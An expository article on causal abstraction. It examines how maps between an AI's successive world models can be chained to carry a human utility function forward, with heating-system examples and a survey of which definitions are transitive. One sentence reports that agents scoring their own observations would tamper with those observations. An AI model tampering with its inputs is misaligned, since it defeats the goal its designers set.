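# Composing causal abstractions across successive revisions of an AI's world model

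## World models, abstraction maps and values defined on a model

A world model is an agent's internal description of what exists, how it behaves and what actions would do. Two agents can have different world models of the same situation, and a single agent's model can change as it learns. A coarser model is a causal abstraction of a finer one if, after translation, the two predict the same effects of interventions. Physicists rely on a relation of this kind when they reason about the temperature of a gas without following its molecules.

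The relation may also help to carry human values into an AI. People state their values in terms of things in a human model of the world, such as warm rooms and healthy patients. An AI may represent the same things quite differently, and may revise its model many times. One proposal is to link each revised model to the previous one with a translation, link the AI's first model to the human one in the same way, and carry the values along the chain. If A_0 is the human model and A_1 to A_n are the AI's successive models, the map τ_k sends each state of A_k to a state of A_(k−1).

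### World models and the values written in them

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about what a world model is, what it should predict and how to build it. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of reality in their minds and try out actions there first. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts as a world model any learned representation of an environment that helps an agent understand it, predict it or decide what to do in it, and adds that different models may work at different levels of abstraction. The Shanghai team's most important requirement for carrying values across revisions is that a useful model must predict how the environment changes when an agent intervenes in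 it, not just which observations tend to occur together.

There is some reason to think that capable agents have causal models of this sort. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps its regret (the reward it loses by acting less than optimally) low across a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The theorem covers only agents that adapt that widely. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the proof extracts the model by querying how the agent's policy changes from one setting to the next. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could identify the model's variables by examining the agent's internals.

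A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, higher for better, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility over what might happen. The designer has to decide what counts as a state. One option is to score the agent's observations directly, which avoids any translation as long as the sensors stay the same. But Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 that several kinds of agent with such utility functions would tamper with their own observations if they could. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of its environment. He acknowledges that the designer then has to write the utility function before the model exists, as descriptions for the agent to match against whatever it learns, and that these descriptions may match nothing.

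The same problem can arise later, when an agent replaces a model that fit its utility function, because the old goal may have no defined value in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent aims to keep a region of space at a given temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum description in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

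### Causal models and the maps between them

To define when a translation between two models succeeds, researchers usually treat both as structural causal models. In such a model, exogenous variables represent outside influences and take their values from a probability distribution. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. This can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

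Each intervention therefore yields its own probability distribution over the states of the model. Modellers also specify which interventions they allow. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs, a window and a switch that nobody can reach, where the only available interventions are to remove one bulb or both.

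Relating a fine model to a coarse one takes two functions. The abstraction map τ sends each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model, and the intervention map ω sends interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain what the two must satisfy by describing two routes from a fine intervention to a coarse outcome. On one route, work out the effects of the intervention in the fine model and translate the resulting states with τ. On the other, translate the intervention itself with ω and work out its effects in the coarse model. Both routes have to end at the same distribution. For the link from A_k to A_(k−1), every allowed intervention i on A_k and every state a of A_(k−1), this means

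P_(k−1)(a | do(ω_k(i))) = Σ P_k(s | do(i)), with the sum running over all states s of A_k for which τ_k(s) = a.

The left side is the probability of a in the coarse model after the translated intervention. The right side is the total probability, after the fine intervention, of all the fine states that translate to a. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this kind of equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction", though they find no consensus on which of the several definitions built around it suits which purpose. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls the distance between the two resulting distributions the abstraction error. A map with zero abstraction error is exact.

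Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions on ω. First, every coarse intervention must have at least one fine counterpart, so that a claim about the coarse model always corresponds to something an agent could do in the fine one. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation. They show with a small example that without the second condition, ω could pair an untouched system with one in which somebody has intervened.

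The equation is hard to satisfy because τ discards detail. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, note that a single coarse intervention usually has many fine counterparts, and consistency has to hold for each of them. Rubenstein and colleagues discuss total cholesterol as a case that fails this test. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. On the current consensus, LDL is harmful and HDL protective, so two diets that raise the total by the same amount can have opposite effects on the heart, and no single prediction from a model containing only the total would be correct for both.

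### A heated home in three models

In a small example of the maps, the human model A_0 has three variables: the heating (off or on), the room (cold or warm) and the resident (uncomfortable or comfortable). The room is warm with probability 0.9 when the heating is on and 0.2 when it is off. The resident is comfortable exactly when the room is warm. If nobody sets the heating, it is on with probability 0.5, regardless of the weather.

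The AI's first model, A_1, replaces the cold or warm room with a temperature in degrees Celsius. It also includes the weather as an exogenous variable, which is mild with probability 0.2, cool with probability 0.7 and freezing with probability 0.1. Without heating, the indoor temperature is 20, 14 or 8 degrees respectively, and heating adds 6 degrees. The resident is comfortable at 18 degrees or more. The second model, A_2, splits the home into a living room, a bedroom and a hall. Heating adds 9 degrees in the living room, 6 in the bedroom and 3 in the hall, and the resident's comfort depends on the average temperature of the three zones.

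Both maps leave the heating h and the resident's comfort c alone and translate only what lies between them:

τ_2(h, z_1, z_2, z_3, c) = (h, (z_1 + z_2 + z_3)/3, c)

τ_1(h, t, c) = (h, warm if t ≥ 18 and cold otherwise, c)

The table follows each combination of heating and weather through the three models. The last column shows the utility from a function on A_0, introduced later, which gives 10 points for a comfortable resident and subtracts 2 for running the heating.

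| Heating | Weather (probability) | Zones in A_2 | Temperature in A_1 | Room in A_0 | Resident | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | mild (0.2) | 29, 26, 23 | 26 | warm | comfortable | 8 |
| on | cool (0.7) | 23, 20, 17 | 20 | warm | comfortable | 8 |
| on | freezing (0.1) | 17, 14, 11 | 14 | cold | uncomfortable | −2 |
| off | mild (0.2) | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | warm | comfortable | 10 |
| off | cool (0.7) | 14, 14, 14 | 14 | cold | uncomfortable | 0 |
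| off | freezing (0.1) | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | cold | uncomfortable | 0 |

Switching the heating on in A_1 leads to 26, 20 or 14 degrees, and τ_1 maps the first two to "warm", with total probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The other route translates the intervention to "switch the heating on" in A_0, where the room is also warm with probability 0.9, so the routes agree. They also agree for switching the heating off, where only the mild day counts as warm and both give 0.2.

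Interventions on the temperature take more care to translate. Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map from τ. They take all the fine states compatible with an intervention, translate them, and check whether the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention. Setting the zones to 23, 20 and 17 passes this test, because the average must be 20 while the heating and the resident may still take any value, as do(temperature = 20) requires in A_1. Setting the temperature to 19, 20 or 25 then translates to do(room = warm).

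Suppose someone fixes only the bedroom at 25 degrees. The other zones can still have any temperature, so the average can too, and the recipe pairs this intervention with doing nothing. Yet warming the bedroom does shift the average. Beckers and Halpern find the same problem when someone intervenes only on the mass of a falling object and the coarse model records its kinetic and potential energy. They exclude such interventions from the allowed set. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise assigns no coarse counterpart to an intervention on only one of two variables that the map merges. In the heating example, the allowed interventions on A_2 therefore set all three zones or none of them. This is a real restriction, since an AI with radiators in every room could easily set one zone alone.

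Another reason averaging works here is that each zone counts equally towards comfort. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in linear models, replacing a block of variables with their average is exact if interventions set whole blocks at once and each variable in the block has the same total effect on the downstream variables, which the coarse model also averages. The map would have failed if the resident had spent all day in the living room. Zones of 26, 17 and 17 degrees and zones of 14, 23 and 23 degrees both average 20, but only the first would leave the resident comfortable.

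### The pulled-back utility

With the maps in place, the human utility function U extends to every later model. De Blanc already used the basic construction for a single change of ontology: take a function from the new ontology to the old one and apply the old utility to its output. (His function returns probabilities over old states, where τ returns one state.) For a chain of n revisions the pulled-back utility is

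U_n = U∘τ_1∘…∘τ_n,

which means: take a state of A_n, apply τ_n first, continue down to τ_1, and score the human-level state that comes out. The maps run from new to old, so the AI never has to guess which of the many fine states a person meant by "warm". It only has to classify the fine states it considers.

In one state of A_2, the heating is on, the zones are at 23, 20 and 17 degrees, and the resident is comfortable. The map τ_2 sends this state to (on, 20 degrees, comfortable), τ_1 sends that to (on, warm, comfortable), and U gives 10 − 2 = 8, so U_2 is 8. In another state, the heating is on, the zones are at 17, 14 and 11 degrees, and the resident is uncomfortable. The maps send it first to (on, 14 degrees, uncomfortable) and then to (on, cold, uncomfortable), so U_2 is −2.

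If every map is exact, expected utilities survive the translation too. Set U_0 = U, so that U_k(s) = U_(k−1)(τ_k(s)) for each state s of A_k. Then for any allowed intervention i on A_k,

E_k[U_k | do(i)] = Σ_s P_k(s | do(i)) × U_(k−1)(τ_k(s))

= Σ_a P_(k−1)(a | do(ω_k(i))) × U_(k−1)(a)

= E_(k−1)[U_(k−1) | do(ω_k(i))].

The second line follows from the first by grouping the fine states according to the coarse state they translate to. All states in a group have the same utility, and the consistency condition gives the group's total probability. Repeating the argument at each link shows that the expected utility is the same at A_0. Every human-level intervention has at least one counterpart at each level, so the result covers all of them.

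In the example, switching the heating on has expected utility 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 in all three models, and switching it off has 0.2 × 10 = 2. Making the room warm by some other means, such as a wood stove, has 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9, because the resident is certain to be comfortable and the heating, which subtracts 2 when it runs, still runs half the time. The expected utility is 9 whether the AI represents the warm room as 19 degrees, as 25 degrees or as any setting of the three zones that averages 18 or more. The human model has 27 interventions, counting doing nothing, since each of its three variables can be left alone or set to either of two values. Each intervention has the same expected utility in all three models, so an AI using U_2 will rank the 27 in the same order as a person using U.

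The only utility function in this construction is U, which is pulled back from A_0. The later models therefore have no independent rewards, which avoids one kind of conflict between the levels. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of decision problems in which the fine and coarse models each have their own reward variable. It proves that the best action in the fine model need not translate to the best action in the coarse one, even when the abstraction is exact. In one counterexample, the map swaps the labels of both the treatments and the outcomes. Every prediction still matches, but the best treatment in one model translates to the worse treatment in the other.

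The heating example is simple because both revisions are refinements, meaning that the old model is still an abstraction of the new one, and every map is exact for the numbers used. These conditions may not hold for an AI that revises its world model many times. Whether the chain can be trusted then depends on three questions. Do the maps compose, so that a chain of abstractions is itself an abstraction? Does the total error stay small when every link is slightly off? Do the values stay fixed, or can the ranking of outcomes drift away from what people meant by it without anyone deciding to change it?

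## Which definitions of causal abstraction can be chained

Researchers have proposed several definitions of causal abstraction, and not all of them are transitive. Suppose A_0 is an abstraction of A_1 under the map τ_1, and A_1 is an abstraction of A_2 under τ_2. The definition is transitive if A_0 must also be an abstraction of A_2 under the composed map τ_1∘τ_2, which applies τ_2 first. If this holds for every chain of two links, it holds for longer chains too, because their links can be composed one at a time.

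The weakest definition of causal abstraction can be chained, but the two strictest ones that Beckers and Halpern propose cannot. The maps on states always compose, so the failures come from the interventions that each definition checks.

### Exact transformations

The weakest definition is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues. It requires the consistency equation and an intervention map ω_k that preserves order and reaches every allowed intervention on A_(k−1). With P_k[i] for the distribution over the states of A_k after intervention i, and τ(P) for the distribution that results from translating every state with τ, the equation shortens to

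τ_k(P_k[i]) = P_(k−1)[ω_k(i)] for every allowed intervention i on A_k.

Nothing in the definition ties ω_k to τ_k, so a modeller may choose them separately.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove in their Lemma 5 that exact transformations are transitive. The proof composes τ with τ and ω with ω. For any allowed intervention i on A_2,

τ_1(τ_2(P_2[i])) = τ_1(P_1[ω_2(i)]) = P_0[ω_1(ω_2(i))].

The first equality is the consistency equation for the newer link. The second is the equation for the older link, applied to the intervention ω_2(i). The other two conditions also carry over. Every intervention on A_0 has a counterpart on A_1, which has a counterpart on A_2, so the composed intervention map reaches every intervention on A_0. If one intervention on A_2 extends another, its translation at A_1 extends or equals the other's, and the same is true at A_0.

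The same lemma shortens some of their other proofs. They prove that a modeller may drop a single variable that has no effects, then chain the result to cover any number of such variables. They do the same for variables that nobody intervenes on.

The second equality in the proof requires the older link to hold for the intervention ω_2(i). Rubenstein and colleagues guarantee this by making the list of allowed interventions part of the model, so A_1 has one list and both links use it. In a real chain, people might verify the two links at different times and with different lists.

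Suppose the AI in the heated home adopts a third model, A_3, which tracks the zone temperatures minute by minute, and that τ_3 maps each history to the temperatures at which it settles. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a map of this kind is exact for linear processes that settle, provided the outside influences stay constant over time. Their list of allowed interventions includes holding any subset of the variables at fixed values for all time, so the list for τ_3 includes holding only the bedroom at 25 degrees. This translates to fixing only the bedroom in A_2, which is not on the list for τ_2 because τ_2 requires interventions to set all three zones or none. The two maps therefore can't be chained for this intervention, even though each is exact on its own list.

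Trimming the list for A_3 solves this without affecting the human model, since holding all three zones is still possible. A mismatch in the other direction is worse. If the only allowed intervention on A_3 were switching the heating, nothing in A_3 would correspond to setting the zones in A_2 or making the room warm in A_0. The equation would still hold for every intervention left on the list, but the chain would no longer connect a human claim about warm rooms to anything the AI could do.

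Transitivity is also of little use if the definition accepts bad links. Beckers and Halpern show that exact transformations can relate two models that have nothing to do with each other. This happens with any two deterministic models if the only allowed intervention is doing nothing and one setting of each model's exogenous variables has probability 1. Each model then has only one possible state. A map that sends every state of one model to the possible state of the other satisfies the consistency equation, and so does a similar map in the opposite direction. If a chain of values included a link like this, Lemma 5 would still apply, but the pulled-back utility would be the same for every state of the newer model, and the AI would be indifferent between all outcomes.

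### Uniform transformations and τ-abstractions

Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is the uniform transformation, which doesn't depend on one conveniently chosen probability distribution. A_(k−1) is a uniform transformation of A_k if, for every distribution over the exogenous variables of A_k, some distribution over those of A_(k−1) makes the transformation exact. The maps τ_k and ω_k must be the same for every distribution.

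The heated home meets this requirement. Suppose the climate changes, so that mild, cool and freezing days have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The room is then warm with probability 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 when the heating is on, and 0.1 when it is off. The old probabilities in the human model A_0, 0.9 and 0.2, are now wrong, but the maps still work once the new ones replace them. An AI that learned better weather statistics could therefore update the probabilities in the human model and keep its translation.

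Uniform transformations are transitive. Given any distribution for A_2, the newer link guarantees a matching distribution for A_1, and the older link then guarantees one for A_0. By Lemma 5, the two exact transformations compose into one. Beckers and Halpern state this result as Theorem 3.9 and leave the proof to the reader. They write the composed map as τ_2∘τ_1, but τ_2 has to act first, so in the usual notation it is τ_1∘τ_2. The theorem covers only uniform transformations, so it doesn't show whether their stricter definitions are transitive.

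They want stricter definitions because a free choice of ω can still hide real differences between models. In one of their examples, two models have the same binary variables, X_1 and X_2. In one model X_2 copies X_1, and in the other the two variables are independent. The only allowed interventions on the copying model set X_1 to some value x, and the only allowed interventions on the independent model set both variables to x. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω pairs these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though only the copying model has a causal link from X_1 to X_2.

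A τ-abstraction rules this out by using the intervention map that Beckers and Halpern derive from τ, as in the heated home. If C(i) is the set of states compatible with intervention i, this derived map, ω_τ, sends i to j exactly when

τ(C(i)) = C(j).

If no j satisfies this, ω_τ is undefined for i. A_(k−1) is a τ-abstraction of A_k if three conditions hold. First, τ_k must reach every state of A_(k−1). Second, there must be a map from the settings of A_k's exogenous variables to those of A_(k−1)'s that reaches every setting and is consistent with τ_k on the effect of every allowed intervention. Third, the allowed interventions on A_(k−1) must be exactly the translations of those on A_k.

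In the copying example, τ maps every state to itself, so ω_τ must map every intervention to itself. It can't pair setting X_1 with setting both variables, so neither model is a τ-abstraction of the other.

Chaining τ-abstractions requires one more step than before, because the composed map τ_1∘τ_2 comes with its own derived intervention map, which might differ from the two derived maps applied in turn. They agree wherever both steps have a translation. Suppose the newer link translates i to j, and the older link translates j to l. Then τ_2(C(i)) = C(j) and τ_1(C(j)) = C(l), so

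τ_1(τ_2(C(i))) = τ_1(C(j)) = C(l).

This is the condition for the composed map to translate i to l. Beckers and Halpern point out that an intervention can have at most one translation, so l is the only one for i. The maps on exogenous variables compose in the same way, so τ-abstractions are transitive, again provided that both links use the same list of interventions for the middle model.

The argument does not work in reverse, because the composed map may translate an intervention that one of the steps cannot. This is harmless for τ-abstractions, since the list of allowed interventions never includes such interventions.

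### Strong and constructive abstractions

In a strong abstraction, the definition computes the list of allowed interventions anew from each map, so the modeller no longer chooses it. The allowed interventions on the fine model are all those that ω_τ can translate, and their translations must include every possible intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model must also be a τ-abstraction of the fine one with these lists.

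Requiring every coarse intervention to make sense is a demanding condition, though it is attractive when the coarse model is a human one. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, with a coarse model that counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Blackening the whole upper half puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half, so no intervention on the pixels can set the upper count to 5,000 and leave the left count free to take any value. The coarse model is a τ-abstraction of the grid if its interventions always set both counts together, but it isn't a strong τ-abstraction.

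A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own block of fine variables. The blocks don't overlap, and some fine variables may belong to none of them. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind in practice, and they conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive.

Neither definition is transitive. A small counterexample has three binary variables, X_1, X_2 and Z, and an exogenous variable U that is 0 or 1.

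- The fine model A_2 has X_2 = U and X_1 = X_2.
- The middle model A_1 has one variable, Y, whose value is a pair of binary digits, with Y = (U, U).
- The coarse model A_0 has one variable, Z, with Z = U.

The map τ_2 combines X_1 and X_2 into the pair Y = (X_1, X_2), and τ_1 keeps only X_1. For example, suppose X_1 is whether a radiator is hot and X_2 is whether a boiler is running. Then Y is the state of the whole heating system, and Z is only whether the radiator is hot.

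The newer link passes. Doing nothing in A_2 is compatible with all four states, which τ_2 sends to all four values of Y, so it translates to doing nothing in A_1. Setting X_1 = a and X_2 = b leaves one state, so it translates to setting Y = (a, b). Setting only one of the two variables leaves two states, which correspond to two values of Y. No intervention on A_1 is compatible with exactly two values, so these interventions have no translation and are left out. The remaining translations include every intervention on A_1. The predictions also match, since both models give (U, U) with no intervention and (a, b) after setting both variables.

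The older link also passes. Doing nothing in A_1 translates to doing nothing in A_0, and setting Y = (a, b) translates to setting Z = a. These translations cover every intervention on A_0. The first member of Y is U with no intervention and a after Y is set to (a, b), as A_0 predicts. Each coarse variable also has its own block, so both links are constructive as well as strong.

The composed map sends (X_1, X_2) directly to X_1. Because the definition requires recomputing the list for this map, we have to consider all nine interventions on A_2.

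| Intervention on A_2 | Translation through A_1 | Translation by the composed map | Value of X_1, and so of Z after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | U |
| X_1 = a | no translation | Z = a | a |
| X_2 = b | no translation | none | b |
| X_1 = a and X_2 = b | Z = a | Z = a | a |

The chain fails in the third row. With X_2 fixed at b, the states (0, b) and (1, b) are both compatible with the intervention. The composed map sends them to Z = 0 and Z = 1, the only values Z has, so the derived map sends setting X_2 to no intervention on Z. But X_1 copies X_2, so setting X_2 = b makes Z equal to b. If U is a fair coin, A_0 predicts that doing nothing leaves the radiator hot half the time, while in A_2 switching the boiler on always makes it hot and switching it off always makes it cold. No distribution over the exogenous variable of A_0 can match all three outcomes.

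The derived map makes this mistake because C(i) depends only on which variables the intervention sets and not on the equations, so the map treats X_1 as free even though X_1 follows X_2. The problem can't appear in the middle model because no intervention there can set only half of Y.

Beckers and Halpern give an example of the same kind of failure within a single link. It has three independent binary variables and a map to the pair (X_1 or X_3, X_2 or X_3), where "or" gives 1 if either variable is 1. Setting X_3 = 0 leaves every pair possible, so it counts as no intervention on the pair. If the three variables are 0 with probabilities a, b and c, the pair (0, 0) has probability abc without intervention and ab after setting X_3 = 0. These are equal only if c = 1, a = 0 or b = 0.

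Another case is an intervention that sets only the bedroom's temperature in the heated home. The map from three zone temperatures to one is a τ-abstraction because its list of allowed interventions excludes interventions like this. It is not a strong τ-abstraction, although Beckers and Halpern list averaging among the constructive abstractions.

### Keeping only inherited interventions

The repair is to inherit the list of interventions through the chain instead of recomputing it. The inherited list contains every fine intervention that ω_2 translates into one that ω_1 can also translate. In the boiler example, these are doing nothing and the four ways of setting both variables. Derived intervention maps compose wherever both steps have a translation, so A_0 is a τ-abstraction of A_2 on this list.

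If both links are strong, every human-level intervention still has an implementation, because every intervention on A_0 is the translation of some intervention on A_1, and that one is the translation of some intervention on A_2. For instance, setting Z = 1 still has two implementations, one with the boiler on and one with it off. The same argument works for a chain of any length.

An AI may well be able to switch the boiler without touching the radiator, but the repaired chain doesn't describe that action in human terms. The pulled-back utility still scores the action, because this utility applies to states. If a hot radiator is worth 1 and a cold one 0, the AI can work out in A_2 that switching off the boiler has expected utility 0. The recomputed list would map the same action to "nothing happened" in the human model, with an expected utility of 0.5.

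Restoring the missing action by translating X_2 = b as Z = b violates the requirement to preserve order, even though it predicts Z correctly. Setting X_1 = 0 and X_2 = 1 extends the intervention X_2 = 1, but its translation is Z = 0, which doesn't extend Z = 1. A modeller who wants the boiler on the list must therefore give up the interventions that set the boiler and radiator to different values. Either list can be right, depending on what the AI can do, but every link in the chain has to use the list that the modeller picks.

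### Definitions from category theory

Two recent papers use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition, to define a causal abstraction as a natural transformation.

In Lorenz and Tull's version, each model comes with a set of queries, such as "what happens to the room if someone sets the heating?" A query takes an input, here a setting for the heating, and gives a probability distribution over outputs. An abstraction pairs coarse queries with fine ones and supplies a translation τ for each kind of input and output. It is a natural transformation if, for every pair, translating before the query and translating after it give the same result. If Q_k is the query on A_k, this means

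τ_k∘Q_k = Q_(k−1)∘τ_k.

Natural transformations compose because one such equation can feed into the next:

τ_1∘τ_2∘Q_2 = τ_1∘Q_1∘τ_2 = Q_0∘τ_1∘τ_2.

Mathematicians usually draw each equation as a square of arrows, and the proof amounts to joining two squares along their shared edge, Q_1. Both links must therefore use the same query on the middle model, as in Lemma 5.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of pairing fine queries with coarse ones. An upward abstraction maps particular fine interventions to coarse ones, as ω does. A downward abstraction maps each coarse query to a single fine one. They state that both kinds compose, and they classify many existing definitions as one or the other. Their version of exact transformations, which requires τ to reach every coarse state but drops the condition on order, is an upward abstraction.

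Constructive abstraction composes in Lorenz and Tull's framework because it is a downward abstraction there. The composed map in the boiler example passes under their definition but fails under Beckers and Halpern's, because the two definitions check different interventions. Lorenz and Tull's definition assigns each coarse variable a block of fine variables and checks only the interventions that set whole blocks. In the boiler example, the block for Z is the block for Y, namely X_1 and X_2 together, so setting X_2 alone is not checked. Beckers and Halpern's definition checks every intervention that ω_τ can translate, including X_2 = b. Lorenz and Tull remark on this difference for strong abstraction, where they also supply ω as part of the abstraction instead of deriving it from τ. Their definitions therefore already include the repair.

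Two of the other relations in their framework, interchange abstraction and counterfactual abstraction, are useful for particular kinds of model. Both are downward abstractions, and both compose. Interchange abstraction, which researchers apply to neural networks, checks only interventions that set variables to values the model itself produces on some input. In the heated home, the model produces temperatures of 8, 14, 20 and 26 degrees, so a chain of interchange abstractions would guarantee nothing about setting the temperature to 25. Counterfactual abstraction is stricter than the other definitions because it requires the models to agree on questions that combine several interventions under the same outside influences, such as whether a room that is warm with the heating on would also have been warm with it off.

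Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, apply the idea to mechanisms, the rules that determine each variable from its direct causes. Each coarse mechanism corresponds to a diagram of fine mechanisms, and translation has to agree with each of these correspondences. In the heated home, the human rule for how heating warms the room corresponds to the rule for temperature in A_1, which corresponds to the rules for the three zones in A_2. They observe that abstractions of this kind compose, so causal models and the abstractions between them form a category.

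Lorenz and Tull found a mistake in the definition. Englberger and Dhami consider only diagrams in which each mechanism appears at most once, and claim that there is then exactly one diagram from any set of variables to any other. But in a model where X causes Y, there are two such diagrams from X to Y. The first feeds the given value of X into the mechanism for Y, and only this one represents an intervention on X. The second discards the given value, generates a new one from X's own mechanism, and feeds that into the mechanism for Y.

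With this fixed, the definition is stricter than Englberger and Dhami intended, and some constructive abstractions no longer meet it. Suppose a boiler that is always on heats two rooms, and the coarse model contains only the rooms. Setting either room's temperature has the same effects in both models. But the abstraction fails the corrected definition, because expressing the two rooms' coarse mechanisms in terms of fine ones uses the boiler's mechanism twice, and the fine model contains it only once. Abstractions that meet the corrected definition can still be chained, because a diagram of diagrams is still a diagram and the translations still compose.

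Englberger and Dhami also describe a second type of abstraction, in which the translation runs from coarse to fine. The usual type groups values that have the same effects. The second type, which they call effect-focused, groups values that respond in the same way to their causes, and spreads each coarse value over the fine values in its group in fixed proportions. A chain made entirely of effect-focused links composes by the same argument as before. That argument fails for a chain that mixes the two types, because the arrows in neighbouring squares point in opposite directions.

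Effect-focused links would also be a weak basis for carrying over an AI's values. They guarantee correct predictions only when the fine values occur in their usual proportions. An AI looking for the best action may deliberately choose one unusual fine value from a group, and its effects may be quite different from those of the other values in the group.

### Composing links inside one model

All the results so far concern chains that run from one model to another. These are easy to confuse with composition within a single pair of models, one fine and one coarse, where we check the abstraction separately for each causal link. Zennaro et al. showed in 2023 that zero error on the links from X to Y and from Y to Z does not guarantee zero error on the effect of X on Z.

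For example, suppose a fine model describes a room with a heater that has an indicator lamp. The heater is on with probability 0.5, the lamp is lit exactly when the heater is on, and the room is warm exactly when the heater is on. The coarse model has the same three variables, and the maps leave their values unchanged. But its causal graph runs from heater to lamp to room, and the room is warm with probability 0.5 whether or not the lamp is lit.

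Checking the effect of the heater on the lamp finds no error, since the lamp follows the heater in both models. Checking the effect of the lamp on the room finds none either. If someone forces the lamp on in the fine model, the heater still runs half the time, so the room is warm with probability 0.5, as the coarse model predicts. But if someone switches on the heater, the room is certain to be warm in the fine model and warm with probability only 0.5 in the coarse one. The coarse model leaves out the direct link from heater to room, and neither check can detect that.

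The example is consistent with transitivity, because the coarse model isn't an exact transformation of the fine one once the list of interventions includes switching the heater. But it shows that to verify each link of a chain, people have to test an intervention against everything in the coarse model, not just the next variable along. Englberger and Dhami allow verification one mechanism at a time, but they first restrict which coarse graphs are acceptable. A modeller may merge two variables, keeping the arrows of both, or delete a variable and connect its causes directly to its effects, provided the deleted variable isn't a common cause of several others. Neither operation could have removed the arrow from heater to room.

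The table gives the result for each definition when every revision is a refinement and every link is exact. Chains that also contain inclusions, where a newer model only adds to an older one, need separate treatment, and errors can build up across approximate links.

| Definition | Transitive? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation (Rubenstein and colleagues) | Yes | Both links use the same allowed interventions on the middle model |
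| Uniform transformation (Beckers and Halpern) | Yes | Same as for exact transformations |
| τ-abstraction (Beckers and Halpern) | Yes | Same again; the derived intervention maps compose wherever both steps have a translation |
| Strong abstraction (Beckers and Halpern) | No | The composite is a τ-abstraction, with every human-level intervention included, if the list keeps only inherited interventions |
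| Constructive abstraction (Beckers and Halpern) | No | The same repair works |
| Constructive abstraction (Lorenz and Tull) | Yes | Interventions set whole blocks of variables |
| Interchange and counterfactual abstraction (Lorenz and Tull) | Yes | Both links use the same type of query |
| Mechanism-level abstraction (Englberger and Dhami, as corrected by Lorenz and Tull) | Yes | Each coarse mechanism corresponds to a diagram of fine ones, and no fine mechanism is used twice |
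| Effect-focused abstraction (Englberger and Dhami) | Yes | Every link in the chain is effect-focused |

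## Revisions that do not simply refine the old model

Defining the pulled-back utility requires a map from each new model to the one before it. A refinement always has such a map, because every fine state belongs to one coarse state. But an AI can also merge states that it used to separate (coarsening), add variables that the old model lacked (extension), or reject the old model as false and adopt a different theory (replacement). A chain of maps back to the human model is guaranteed only if every revision is a refinement or there is a substitute for each missing map.

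| Revision | What changes | Maps between the models | Do the values carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Old states split into finer ones | Exact, from new to old | Yes |
| Coarsening | Old states merge | Exact, from old to new | Only if merged states have equal utility |
| Extension | New variables join the old ones | From old to new by filling in the new variables at random; from new to old by dropping them | Yes, but dropping variables may give wrong predictions when someone intervenes on them |
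| Replacement | A different theory takes over | Approximate, in both directions or through a third model | Approximately at best |

### Coarsening

Suppose the AI in the heated home has the temperature model A_1, but now only has to stop the pipes from freezing. It adopts a cruder A_2, which records whether the heating is on and whether the home is safe (10 degrees or more) or at risk, and leaves out the resident. The map between the models, σ, runs from old to new:

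σ(h, t, c) = (h, safe if t ≥ 10 and at risk otherwise)

A_2 is an exact abstraction of A_1. In both models, the home is always safe when the heating is on, and safe with probability 0.9 when it is off.

The coarsening σ merges states that people rank differently. The state (on, 20 degrees, comfortable) has utility 8 and (on, 14 degrees, uncomfortable) has utility −2, but σ maps both to (on, safe). Any utility function on A_2 gives (on, safe) a single number, so it can't match both. A utility function carries over to a coarser model only if it is constant on each group of merged states. Merging 19 and 20 degrees would have been harmless, since the resident is comfortable at either.

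A utility function V on A_2 can at best average utilities. With the heating on, the average utility is 7, so V(on, safe) = 7. Likewise, V(off, safe) = 2/0.9, or about 2.2, and V(off, at risk) = 0. These values give the right expected utilities for switching the heating on (7) and off (2), but not for interventions on the temperature. In A_1, holding the home at 20 degrees has expected utility 9, and holding it at 14 degrees has expected utility −1. Both interventions translate to "make the home safe" in A_2, which has an expected utility of about 4.6.

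Now suppose the AI adopts the three-zone model as A_3, and τ_3 maps it to A_2 by checking whether the average temperature is at least 10 degrees. A_3 separates the merged states again: zones of 23, 20 and 17 degrees leave the resident comfortable, and zones of 17, 14 and 11 don't. But with the heating on, τ_3 sends both to (on, safe), so V∘τ_3 gives both a utility of 7. The AI represents the resident's comfort again but is indifferent to it. No later revision can fix this through A_2, because A_2 has only one state for both cases.

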